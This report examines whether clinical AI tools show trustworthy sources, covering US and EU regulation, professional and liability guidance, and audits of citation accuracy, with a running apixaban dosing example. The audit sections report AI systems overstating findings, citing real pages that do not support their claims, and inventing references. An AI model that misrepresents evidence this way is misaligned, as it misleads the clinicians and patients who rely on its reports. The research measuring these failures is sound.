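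Most of these requirements are about to end. In December 2025, ONC proposed the HTI-5 rule, which would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and dropped the source attributes for predictive tools, known as "model cards". The final rule of 26 October 2026 was much narrower. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removes 14 criteria and revises seven. It still abolishes the model cards and the developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, both from 28 December 2026. What happens to the citations for evidence-based tools is less clear, because *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the whole paragraph on displaying source attributes as removed but describes the change as one to predictive tools.

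According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. At the proposal stage, the agency also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

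A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software, and Nonalgorithmic agrees. A card can be useful to a purchasing committee even if no doctor opens it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal.

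ONC's argument that the FDA handles safety is weaker for exempt software, which the FDA does not review. Developers who want the exemption still have a reason to disclose much of the same information, including the intended patients, the data and the validation results. But the FDA only recommends these disclosures, and they do not include the tool's funding. Hospitals can also require the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic suggests, although a small hospital may lack the bargaining power.

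### Europe regulates the tool even if it shows its sources

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. A simple search engine for medical papers is not a device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale, even if the doctor can review its sources. The manufacturer also has to support its safety and performance claims with clinical evidence, so European device law is closer to the view that tested results come first.

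The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent assessment of the device. A tool that recommends an apixaban dose for a particular patient might therefore be exempt from device regulation in the US but count as both a medical device and high-risk AI in the EU.

Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, as well as any features that help explain its output. These features could include showing sources, but Article 13 does not require a reference for each claim.

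Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result. For apixaban, a hospital could meet these aims more easily with a tool that displays the dosing table. Unlike the FDA's criterion, Article 14 applies to regulated products and is not a route to exemption.

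Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the AI's role and the Decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also rely on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes deciding who qualifies for public health services and triaging emergency patients. A patient whom triage software sent to the back of the queue might have this right, but the woman on apixaban would not, because her doctor's tool is high-risk only as a medical device.

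The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that they are in force. The amendments postpone the obligations for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, and those for the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready.

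According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act. Those sections include Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation. They also include the rules that define high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone could use that right before December 2027.

Industry groups had asked that manufacturers only have to comply through device law, and the European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices into a part of the AI Act with far fewer direct obligations. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the final compromise rejected this, so manufacturers will have to satisfy both laws. The overlap may still shrink, because the European Commission can limit how the AI Act applies where a sector's own law already has similar requirements,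 according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Software that reads scans could stay exempt if it remains the same for years, but a question-answering service may soon lose its exemption if its developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

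## What professional bodies and liability rules expect of clinicians

Device law regulates a tool and its maker. A doctor who prescribes apixaban after consulting the tool answers to her licensing body and, if her patient is harmed and sues, to a court. Professional bodies mostly agree that she is responsible for the decision, but they differ on what she needs from the tool to decide.

### Four different requests

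A professional body can ask for a source for each answer, an explanation of how the model reached it, evidence that the tool works, or disclosure to the patient. A tool that meets one of these requests may fail the others. For example, software that reads scans can have excellent trial results but cite no sources.

The American Medical Association (AMA) represents US doctors but does not license them. Its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* contains the policy it adopted in November 2024, and its delegates added policies on explanations in 2025 and on evidence in 2026. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors, and advised those boards in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The General Medical Council (GMC), which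 licenses British doctors, answers common questions in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) is a more recent comparison.

| | Source for each answer | Explanation of the model's output | Evidence that the tool works | Telling patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | Working on standards | Expected, with rare exceptions | Developers should disclose it | Yes, if AI affects decisions about care |
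| FSMB | No | A "reasonable interpretation" from the doctor | Hospitals should give doctors performance reports | Yes, with consent beforehand |
| GMC | No | No | Leaves testing to those who do it | Yes, including uncertainties and alternatives |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | No, but doctors should check accuracy | A general understanding of the tool | Doctors should satisfy themselves that it is safe | Yes, with consent if AI plays a significant role |

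The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, aim their AI guidance mainly at governments, developers and hospitals. WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text, recommends independent audits once a model is in wide use, with published results for different kinds of user. In 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued voluntary guidance recommending that hospitals get validation evidence from vendors, monitor tools after installing them, report safety problems, and tell patients when AI directly affects their care.

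In CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a work group comes closer to asking for sources. It suggests that before a hospital adopts a decision support tool, all the tool's citations should be verifiable, at least 90% of its output should agree with specialty guidelines, and hallucinations should stay below 5% in output with references. The framework sets no test for "verifiable", and the loose check in CHAI's demonstration notebook, described earlier, would pass papers that don't support the claims they are cited for.

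### An explanation is not a citation

In June 2025 the AMA decided that explainable AI, backed by safety and efficacy data, should be the norm in clinical care. Robeznieks (2025) reports in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* that the explanation must describe how the device arrived at its output, in a form that a qualified person can interpret and act on. An independent body should judge whether it does, because the developer's own claim is not enough. The AMA also said that explanations cannot replace other evidence of safety, such as randomised trials, which is consistent with the view of those who prioritise tested results.

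The trade publication HealthLeaders reported that "explainable" meant a tool "should be able to cite sources" or back up its decisions with data that clinicians can review, but the AMA's published wording doesn't say that. A tool that answers from memory and cites a guideline afterwards would meet HealthLeaders' definition, but not a requirement to explain how it got the answer. MYCIN could meet the AMA's requirement by printing the rules it used, even if it cited no studies.

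A year later, the AMA addressed sources in a policy described in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026). Under the policy, it will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for "evidence attribution" in decision support. Doctors should have enough information to make sound decisions, which "may include" evidence grades and data sources, depending on the tool. The AMA wants firmer rules for insurers. When they use AI to refuse payment for treatment, the law would require them to give the doctor and patient the specific clinical logic, the evidence-based sources and the version history. A doctor would then have a clearer claim to see the sources behind an insurer's refusal to pay for apixaban than the sources behind a decision-support tool's advice on the dose.

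### What patients should hear

The AMA wants doctors to disclose AI that directly affects treatment decisions and to record its use in the notes. It distinguishes this from informed consent, which it thinks can add paperwork and delay care. The FSMB wants doctors to get consent before they apply a tool to a patient's care, because the patient's data may go into it. That reason applies much less when a doctor asks about apixaban and kidney function without identifying anyone.

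The Medical Council of New Zealand accepts a simple statement for low-risk AI, but requires doctors to explicitly tell patients about high-risk AI that influences clinical decisions.

The 76-year-old woman would probably find it more useful to know that the American and European labels disagree about her dose than to know that her doctor used AI. The FSMB says that doctors must be able to explain treatment options independently, and that reading out an AI-generated list of risks is not informed consent. A doctor who has read the sources is better prepared for that conversation, whether or not she mentions the software.

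### Following the advice, or rejecting it

Malpractice law has no separate standard for doctors who use AI. A patient who sues generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done, and that this caused an injury. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Neither case involved software, but a doctor who defends a dose only by saying that the computer recommended it has not shown that a responsible body of medical opinion supports the dose, or that such an opinion would have a logical basis.

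How far a doctor may rely on AI is unsettled. In 2024 the AMA said there was not yet "any clear legal standard" for liability and that the courts would probably have to develop one. The AMA cited no malpractice ruling on the question. It expects AI to become part of the standard of care in some specialties, and patients might then also sue doctors for failing to use it.

In a 2019 article in *JAMA*, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that a doctor risks liability only if she departs from standard care and the patient is worse off as a result. If AI recommends an unusual treatment, the legally safe choice is therefore to reject it, even when that treatment would have been better for the patient. They worried that this would encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already intended to do.

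In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer studied how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. They gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought the doctor no similar protection. Participants were responding to short stories, not giving verdicts after a trial, and the stories did not vary whether the AI showed its sources.

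Licensing boards can act even when no patient has been injured. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), a doctor who follows an AI recommendation without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from a recommendation should document why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient does badly. The reason should generally be that following the recommendation would not have met the standard of care. The FSMB also says that once a tool has produced a result, doctors cannot ignore it and must record how they used it.

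Taken literally, this would require doctors to write a note every time they typed a clinical question about a patient, even if the answer was useless. The Medical Council of New Zealand is more selective, asking doctors to record when AI influences a decision, but to give their reasoning only if the use of AI is unusual or if rejecting its advice has significant implications for the patient.

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, has received few complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI. HSJ (2026), a health service news outlet, found that it received eight in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints after an initial review and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July. The figures don't show which tools were involved or whether any of them cited sources.

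### When a visible source protects a doctor, and when it exposes her

A doctor who reads a source can use it to give the rationale that the FSMB wants. Suppose the doctor in Boston opens the dosing table, sees that her patient meets one of the three criteria, and reads the footnote about the patients the main trial excluded. She writes in the notes that she chose the labelled dose, that the evidence at this level of kidney function is weak, and that she discussed the bleeding risk. If the patient later bleeds, the doctor can defend her decision with the reasons she recorded. Her defence comes from the guideline and her own judgement, so it would be almost as strong if she had found the table without AI.

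Suppose a doctor in Berlin uses the same tool, sees "5 mg twice daily" with a link to the American label, and prescribes it without opening the link. The European label recommends 2.5 mg for this patient. If the patient bleeds, the patient's lawyer can point out that the screen showed the source was American. The doctor would have had to explain why she didn't check the European label even if the tool had given no source, but the citation makes the omission look worse. The tool's log may also show that she never clicked the link.

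The AMA expects transparency to help doctors on the whole, because it helps a court locate the error and divide the blame. It warns that doctors who rely on tools whose developers disclose little will probably face more liability, and that pleading ignorance of how a system works will probably weaken a defence. But this advice is mainly about the tool as a whole, such as which patients it is intended for and how it was validated. The AMA also wants to protect doctors who neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about a tool's quality and safety. A doctor who has repeatedly seen citations that don't match the answers has reason to know, so visible sources could narrow that protection.

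### Rules that assume the doctor can judge the answer

All of this advice depends on the doctor being able to evaluate the tool's output. The AMA wants a "qualified human" to intervene in decisions influenced by AI, and defines that person as a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without AI. The Medical Council of New Zealand tells doctors to use AI only where they are competent and can interpret its output accurately. But doctors may turn to these tools because a question falls outside their usual field.

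In its summary of the scientific council report behind the 2025 policy, the AMA says that if an algorithm can't be explained, doctors may feel compelled to act on information without knowing where it came from or being able to assess its accuracy. Doctors therefore need something like traceability to meet their professional duty to evaluate an answer. But none of the four bodies in the table tells doctors to avoid tools that can't provide a source for each answer. The Medical Council of New Zealand comes closest to acknowledging the difficulty by asking doctors to check output only "as far as is reasonably practicable".

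The FSMB's treatment of black boxes is harder to apply. It would not ban them, and it accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain step by step how one reached its recommendation. The FSMB says she should still offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how it got there and explain why following or ignoring the output meets the standard of care. A guideline would let her explain why the dose is acceptable, but she has no good way to know how a language model arrived at it. A plausible explanation would be the "ersatz understanding" that Babic and colleagues warned about. Sara Gerke, one of Babic's co-authors, was an expert member of the FSMB committee that produced the report.

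The American exemption for software whose advice a professional can review adds to the difficulty. The lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson told Law360 that the FSMB's approach fits the exemption, since the decision belongs to the doctor and state boards oversee doctors. The FDA doesn't review an exempt tool, because a doctor will judge its advice. The FSMB would like developers to design tools that boards can audit, but boards have no authority over the tools and can't order developers to do this.

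That gap is wider for software that works with little or no supervision. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on such software. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) lists disclosure, documentation and the standard of care among the group's topics.

### The case for putting more of the duty on vendors and hospitals

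A doctor sees a tool's answers one at a time, so she has difficulty noticing a pattern of errors. Suppose a tool gets 1 in 200 anticoagulant doses wrong and a doctor asks it two such questions a week. She will see a wrong dose about once every two years and may not recognise it. If the tool answers 100,000 of these questions a month, about 500 answers will be wrong, and its developer has the logs and staff to look for them. The developer can also correct the answer for every user.

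The AMA argues on similar grounds that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. It wants developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for system failures and to carry insurance. It also says that if a contract forbids users to discuss a tool's flaws, the party enforcing that clause should be liable for any harm. MDDUS's *AI in the NHS must support doctors* warns against using AI to "transfer new risks onto the doctors expected to use it". The AMA represents doctors and MDDUS defends them against claims, so both have an interest in moving liability away from doctors, but that doesn't weaken the point about who can see the errors.

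British guidance already divides responsibility to some extent. The GMC holds doctors responsible for their decisions, and expects the people who create, test and update a technology to remain responsible for those tasks once it is in use. CQC, England's care regulator, lists steps for general practices in *GP mythbuster 109*, including checking that the developer meets the NHS safety standard DCB0129 and carrying out a clinical risk assessment. These checks cover the product and how the practice uses it, so they could catch a badly maintained corpus before any doctor relied on it.

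It is less clear who is liable when such checks fail. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health regulators, asked in its workshop report *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (April 2026) who would be legally responsible if a wrong AI recommendation harmed someone. It described the guidance for professionals as limited. Members of the National AI Commission, which advised the British government, agreed that uncertainty over liability was a significant barrier to adoption. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

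Vendors and hospitals can't take over the whole duty, because some errors are visible only to someone who knows the patient. A developer can keep the apixaban table current and show the footnote beside it, but can't know that this woman has started taking ibuprofen, which raises her risk of bleeding. Doctors also need some reason to keep checking. But the AMA would assign all liability to whoever requires doctors to use a tool, if the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk. Under that rule, a hospital that required a tool whose sources its doctors couldn't open might have to pay for errors that those sources would have revealed.

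## Whether the cited sources support the answers

A doctor who sees a reference beside "5 mg twice daily" will probably assume that the cited document recommends that dose. Researchers have tested this assumption by splitting AI answers into statements and comparing each one with the pages cited for it. In recent tools that search before answering, they found few invented references but many real pages that don't support the statements that cite them. Some of these audits used medical questions and others general ones, and they counted support in different ways.

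### SourceCheckup

The usual baseline for medical answers is SourceCheckup, an automated test introduced by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* It works like this:

1. GPT-4 writes a question from a web page. The pages come from the Mayo Clinic's advice for patients, UpToDate's articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
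2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements. For example, a sentence about how many men and how many women with a certain gene variant develop iron overload becomes two statements.
4. The software downloads the cited pages.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every page, so an answer with three statements and two sources needs six comparisons.

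A statement passes if any cited page supports it. This rule is generous because a model is not penalized for attaching a reference to the wrong sentence or listing irrelevant pages. To check GPT-4's judgments, three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

The first version of the study used 1,200 questions. The journal version, from April 2025, used 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. In both versions, 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that none of the cited pages supported. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements had no support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so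 these figures are only a starting point for judging current tools.

### How unsupported statements add up

An answer usually makes several claims, and a doctor may need all of them to be right. Suppose each claim has a 70% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The chance that all n claims are supported is then 0.7ⁿ, which is 49% for two claims, 17% for five and 6% for eight.

In a sample that a doctor checked for SourceCheckup, 72 answers contained 330 statements, or between four and five each. If unsupported statements occurred independently, about a fifth of answers that long would be fully supported. But slightly over half of the answers from GPT-4o with web search were fully supported, which suggests that unsupported statements cluster in some answers while many answers have none.

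Differences in length explain part of the gap, since a short answer has fewer statements that could be unsupported. But with independent errors, only 38% of answers would be fully supported even if half had one statement and half had eight. A bigger uncertainty is that the 72 answers probably came from GPT-4 without web search. If the searching model's answers averaged only two statements, independent errors would explain the result and there would be no evidence of clustering.

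Spot checks would be more useful if unsupported statements clustered in certain answers. Suppose all answers are the same length, half are fully supported, and 30% of all statements are unsupported. Then 60% of the statements in the other half of the answers are unsupported. If a doctor checks one statement at random and finds no support, she should distrust the rest of the answer. If the statement is supported, the chance that the whole answer is supported rises from 50% to 71%. If errors were instead independent and each answer had five statements, one successful check would leave only a 24% chance that the other four were all supported.

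### Google's AI Overviews on medical questions

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its ordinary search results. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). Google returned an overview for 96% of them.

The overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the team could check about half of them against a cited page. Another 21% were factual statements without a citation, and 18% were headings or conversational text. The team could not settle the remaining 11%, mostly because a cited page would not load.

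A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) found support for 47.1% of the checkable statements. In a sample of 100 statements, people found support for 67 and the classifier for 54. After correcting for this difference, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the checkable statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. If uncited factual statements are also counted, only about 40% of the total had a supporting citation.

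In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

Overviews also had no citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. This may be partly because HealthBench questions are longer than ordinary searches. Among shorter questions, uncited overviews were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

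The audit also used an AI grader to score each overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The scores had almost no relationship to how well the citations supported the statements (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Overviews without citations scored 40% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39%.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The web pages may be out of date, the model may rely mostly on its training, or it may add citations after it has determined its answer. The scoring may also contribute, because most of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for omissions, which checking citations can't reveal. Every claim in an overview could be supported by its sources even if the overview left out the symptom that should send someone to hospital.

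For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of those overviews made such a claim. One claim to avoid was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

Chatbots have similar problems with health questions from the public. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes an audit of five popular chatbots published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Tiller and colleagues judged half of the 250 answers somewhat or highly problematic, although the questions had clear evidence-based answers. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the chatbots often gave inaccurate information in an authoritative tone.

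### Search and research agents on general questions

Two larger audits of search tools used general questions, so their percentages may not apply to medicine. The audits are still useful because they separate steps that SourceCheckup combines.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with references. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models in May 2026 or earlier. For each citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

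| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Links from GPT-5.4 almost always lead to a relevant page, but about half the time the page does not support the claim it is cited for. A reader who only glanced at the page title would not notice the problem.

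In a follow-up test, more searching lowered the share of cited claims that the sources supported for both models. When GPT-5.4 could make up to two tool calls, such as searches, the sources supported 79% of its cited claims. That share fell to 46% with ten calls and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

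Their method may make support look somewhat lower than it is. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, their software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belongs only to the last one. The AI judge also counts uncertain cases as unsupported. Neither practice explains why support fell so far as searches increased, unless longer searches also changed where the models placed their citations.

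Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, examined where support for a claim could be found when the nearest citation didn't provide it. They used 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts directly to models from the same companies. An AI judge, which agreed with people on 93% of a sample, compared claims with the cited pages and with pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite.

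The citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the system. Some other claims had support in a page cited elsewhere in the same answer. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of the pages. These claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy.

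The measured rate of support depends heavily on which pages are counted as sources. SourceCheckup's rule would count a claim about an apixaban dose as supported if the right guideline appeared anywhere in the list of references, even if a doctor who opened only the link nearest the claim would not find the dose there. If the guideline was only among the uncited search results, the claim would have a good basis, but she would have no way to find it.

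People using general chatbots for health questions may also get no sources, because the model may answer without searching the web. On ChatGPT, health prompts led to a web search less often than travel prompts did.

### Conclusions that are stronger than the evidence

A cited page may support only part of a claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies one version of this problem, called "smoothing", in which an agent turns mixed or limited findings into a firm conclusion. The paper's measure covers only claims that are too strong, so it doesn't show how often agents are too cautious.

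In work released in October 2026, researchers tested seven systems on four sets of general research questions. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for exceptions, limits and contrary results. An AI judge then compared the conclusion with all the evidence and scored it from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

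Every system scored 3 or more for overstatement on at least 22% of its conclusions. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6 did best, while Gemini Deep Research reached that score on 85% to 93%. In one case, an agent wrote that a privacy technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data, but the cited papers showed that it could reduce the problem but did not remove it.

Judging overstatement is difficult for people too. Two human raters gave the same score to only 58% of 73 sampled claims, although their scores were within one point of each other on 96%. One rater agreed with 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so some of the flagged conclusions are debatable.

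A yes-or-no test of whether a source supports a claim can miss overstatement, because the source may contain a sentence that agrees with the claim. Suppose a tool gives the doctor the answer "apixaban 5 mg twice daily is safe and effective in severe kidney impairment" and cites the atrial fibrillation guideline. The guideline's dosing table lists 5 mg for this range of kidney function, so a quick check might pass the claim. But the claim is too strong because, as the table's footnote states, the main trial excluded patients like the 76-year-old woman.

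Agents overstate their conclusions partly because they rarely open the pages they cite. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets, typically under 600 characters, which could easily leave out a study's limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions that scored 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing the documents or the instructions alone helped much less. A developer of a medical tool could make the same two changes but would have to test whether they work as well on clinical evidence.

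### Two mistakes by OpenEvidence

A 2026 study in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* shows that OpenEvidence's answers can be wrong, even though the tool draws on medical literature and should therefore be less exposed to poor web pages. Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reviewed earlier research on the tool and asked it specific questions about drug treatment.

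UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two of the problems with OpenEvidence. The tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart drug, and the school warns of "a dangerously high drug dose". When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply.

In the miscarriage case, a doctor could open the reference and find real research that seems to be on the right subject. To notice the mistake, she would have to compare the patients and treatment studied with her own patient. Neither a list of references nor a summary without those details would help her. According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin group of health librarians, earlier research had largely overlooked mistakes in how the tool summarises its sources.

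A wrong dose is easier to catch if the cited source gives the right one. But many heart drugs have different doses for different conditions, so a source can appear to confirm a mistake. For example, the US label for apixaban gives 10 mg twice daily for the first week of treating a clot in the leg or lung. If a tool recommended 10 mg for the woman with atrial fibrillation and cited the label, the doctor would find that number there and would have to notice that it was in the section on a different disease.

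The Wisconsin team chose particular questions, so the study shows what can happen but not how often it happens. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools together with other resources.

OpenEvidence's references seem to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that the tool returned for 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated citations, though three abstracts had attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported the answers. The tool returned an average of 33 citations per prompt, so few doctors would have time to check this themselves.

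### Three kinds of failure, and what software can catch

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports the claim but does not apply to the patient. These failures correspond to the three questions Peng and Feng ask about a cited source. Software is good at detecting invented sources, less reliable at detecting unsupported claims, and poor at detecting sources that don't apply to the patient.

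Models often invented sources when they wrote references from memory. In the first SourceCheckup study, only 40% to 70% of the links from models without web access led to a valid page. Few of the dead links appeared in the Internet Archive, which suggests that most were invented rather than removed later. Invented links have become rare with search, and Amani and colleagues found them in only 1% to 2% of citations. A program can catch nearly all of them by looking up each reference and comparing its title, authors and date with the record. The comparison is needed because a made-up PubMed number can have the right number of digits or belong to an unrelated paper.

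Real sources that don't support the claim are now a much bigger problem. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* gives two examples from SourceCheckup. In one, the model's claim was the opposite of the source's conclusion. In the other, a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use lower currents.

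An AI judge can catch many such cases by comparing the statement with the source, but it also raises false alarms. In the sample of 100 statements from AI Overviews, people found 33 unsupported. The AI judge caught 30 of these and also flagged 16 that people considered supported, so about a third of its warnings were wrong.

As a tool makes fewer unsupported statements, false alarms make up a larger share of the warnings. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 statements and 50 lack support. With the same error rates, the classifier would catch about 45 of the 50 but would also flag about 227 of the 950 supported ones. Only one warning in six would be correct, and doctors might stop reading them. The sample is small and better judges exist, but even a good judge needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful on a good tool. It also needs the full document, because an exception to the sentence the model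 relied on may appear two paragraphs later.

A source that supports the claim but doesn't fit the patient will pass both checks. The research in the miscarriage answer was real, and a summary of it could be accurate. Software can catch some mismatches if it has details of both the patient and the people studied. For the woman who needs apixaban, a program could compare her kidney clearance of 22 mL/min with the trial's cutoff of 25 and show a warning, but only if the system had retrieved the footnote and the doctor had entered her blood test and weight. If the doctor had typed only "apixaban dose in atrial fibrillation", the program would have had no patient details to compare with the cutoff.

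## Whether retrieval makes answers more accurate

Retrieval can improve an answer with poor references or worsen one whose references look fine. To find out whether it helps or harms more often, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with and without retrieval. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* and had medical experts assess each stage of the process. They found that an ordinary retrieval system made the answers slightly worse.

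### Eighteen experts, 200 questions

The team took 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation service and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question twice, once without retrieval and once with 16 passages retrieved from a corpus of PubMed articles, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. The researchers chose this set-up after surveying 35 published medical systems, so it fairly represents common practice, though both models are now old.

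The experts worked from a list of 1,924 "must-have statements", about ten per question, each a fact that an adequate answer needs. Nine medical students marked which passages contained these facts and which the models cited. Nine residents and clinical fellows marked the answers for errors and omissions, without knowing which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. Together they made 80,482 judgements.

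Most of the problems began with the search. Only 21.8% of the 16 passages retrieved for each question, or about three or four, contained any part of a must-have fact. For 31% of questions, none did. Together, the 16 passages covered 41% of the must-have facts, and only 28% for the exam questions. Giving the models more passages raised coverage slowly and brought in more irrelevant text.

Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27%. Llama also drew a third of its references from memory, and the researchers could not find 77% of the ones they sampled.

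With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Both models also left out more of the must-have facts. GPT-4o's drop amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact size of the drop means little. But nothing in these results suggests that retrieval helped. On a larger set of 308 exam questions, GPT-4o's score fell only slightly, from 71.1% to 70.5%, while Llama's fell from 49.4% to 45.8%.

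### Why correct content went missing

An irrelevant passage can put a mistake into an answer. In response to a question about ibuprofen, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose because a study it cited had used that dose. The study measured how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose was safe. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of them in its reply.

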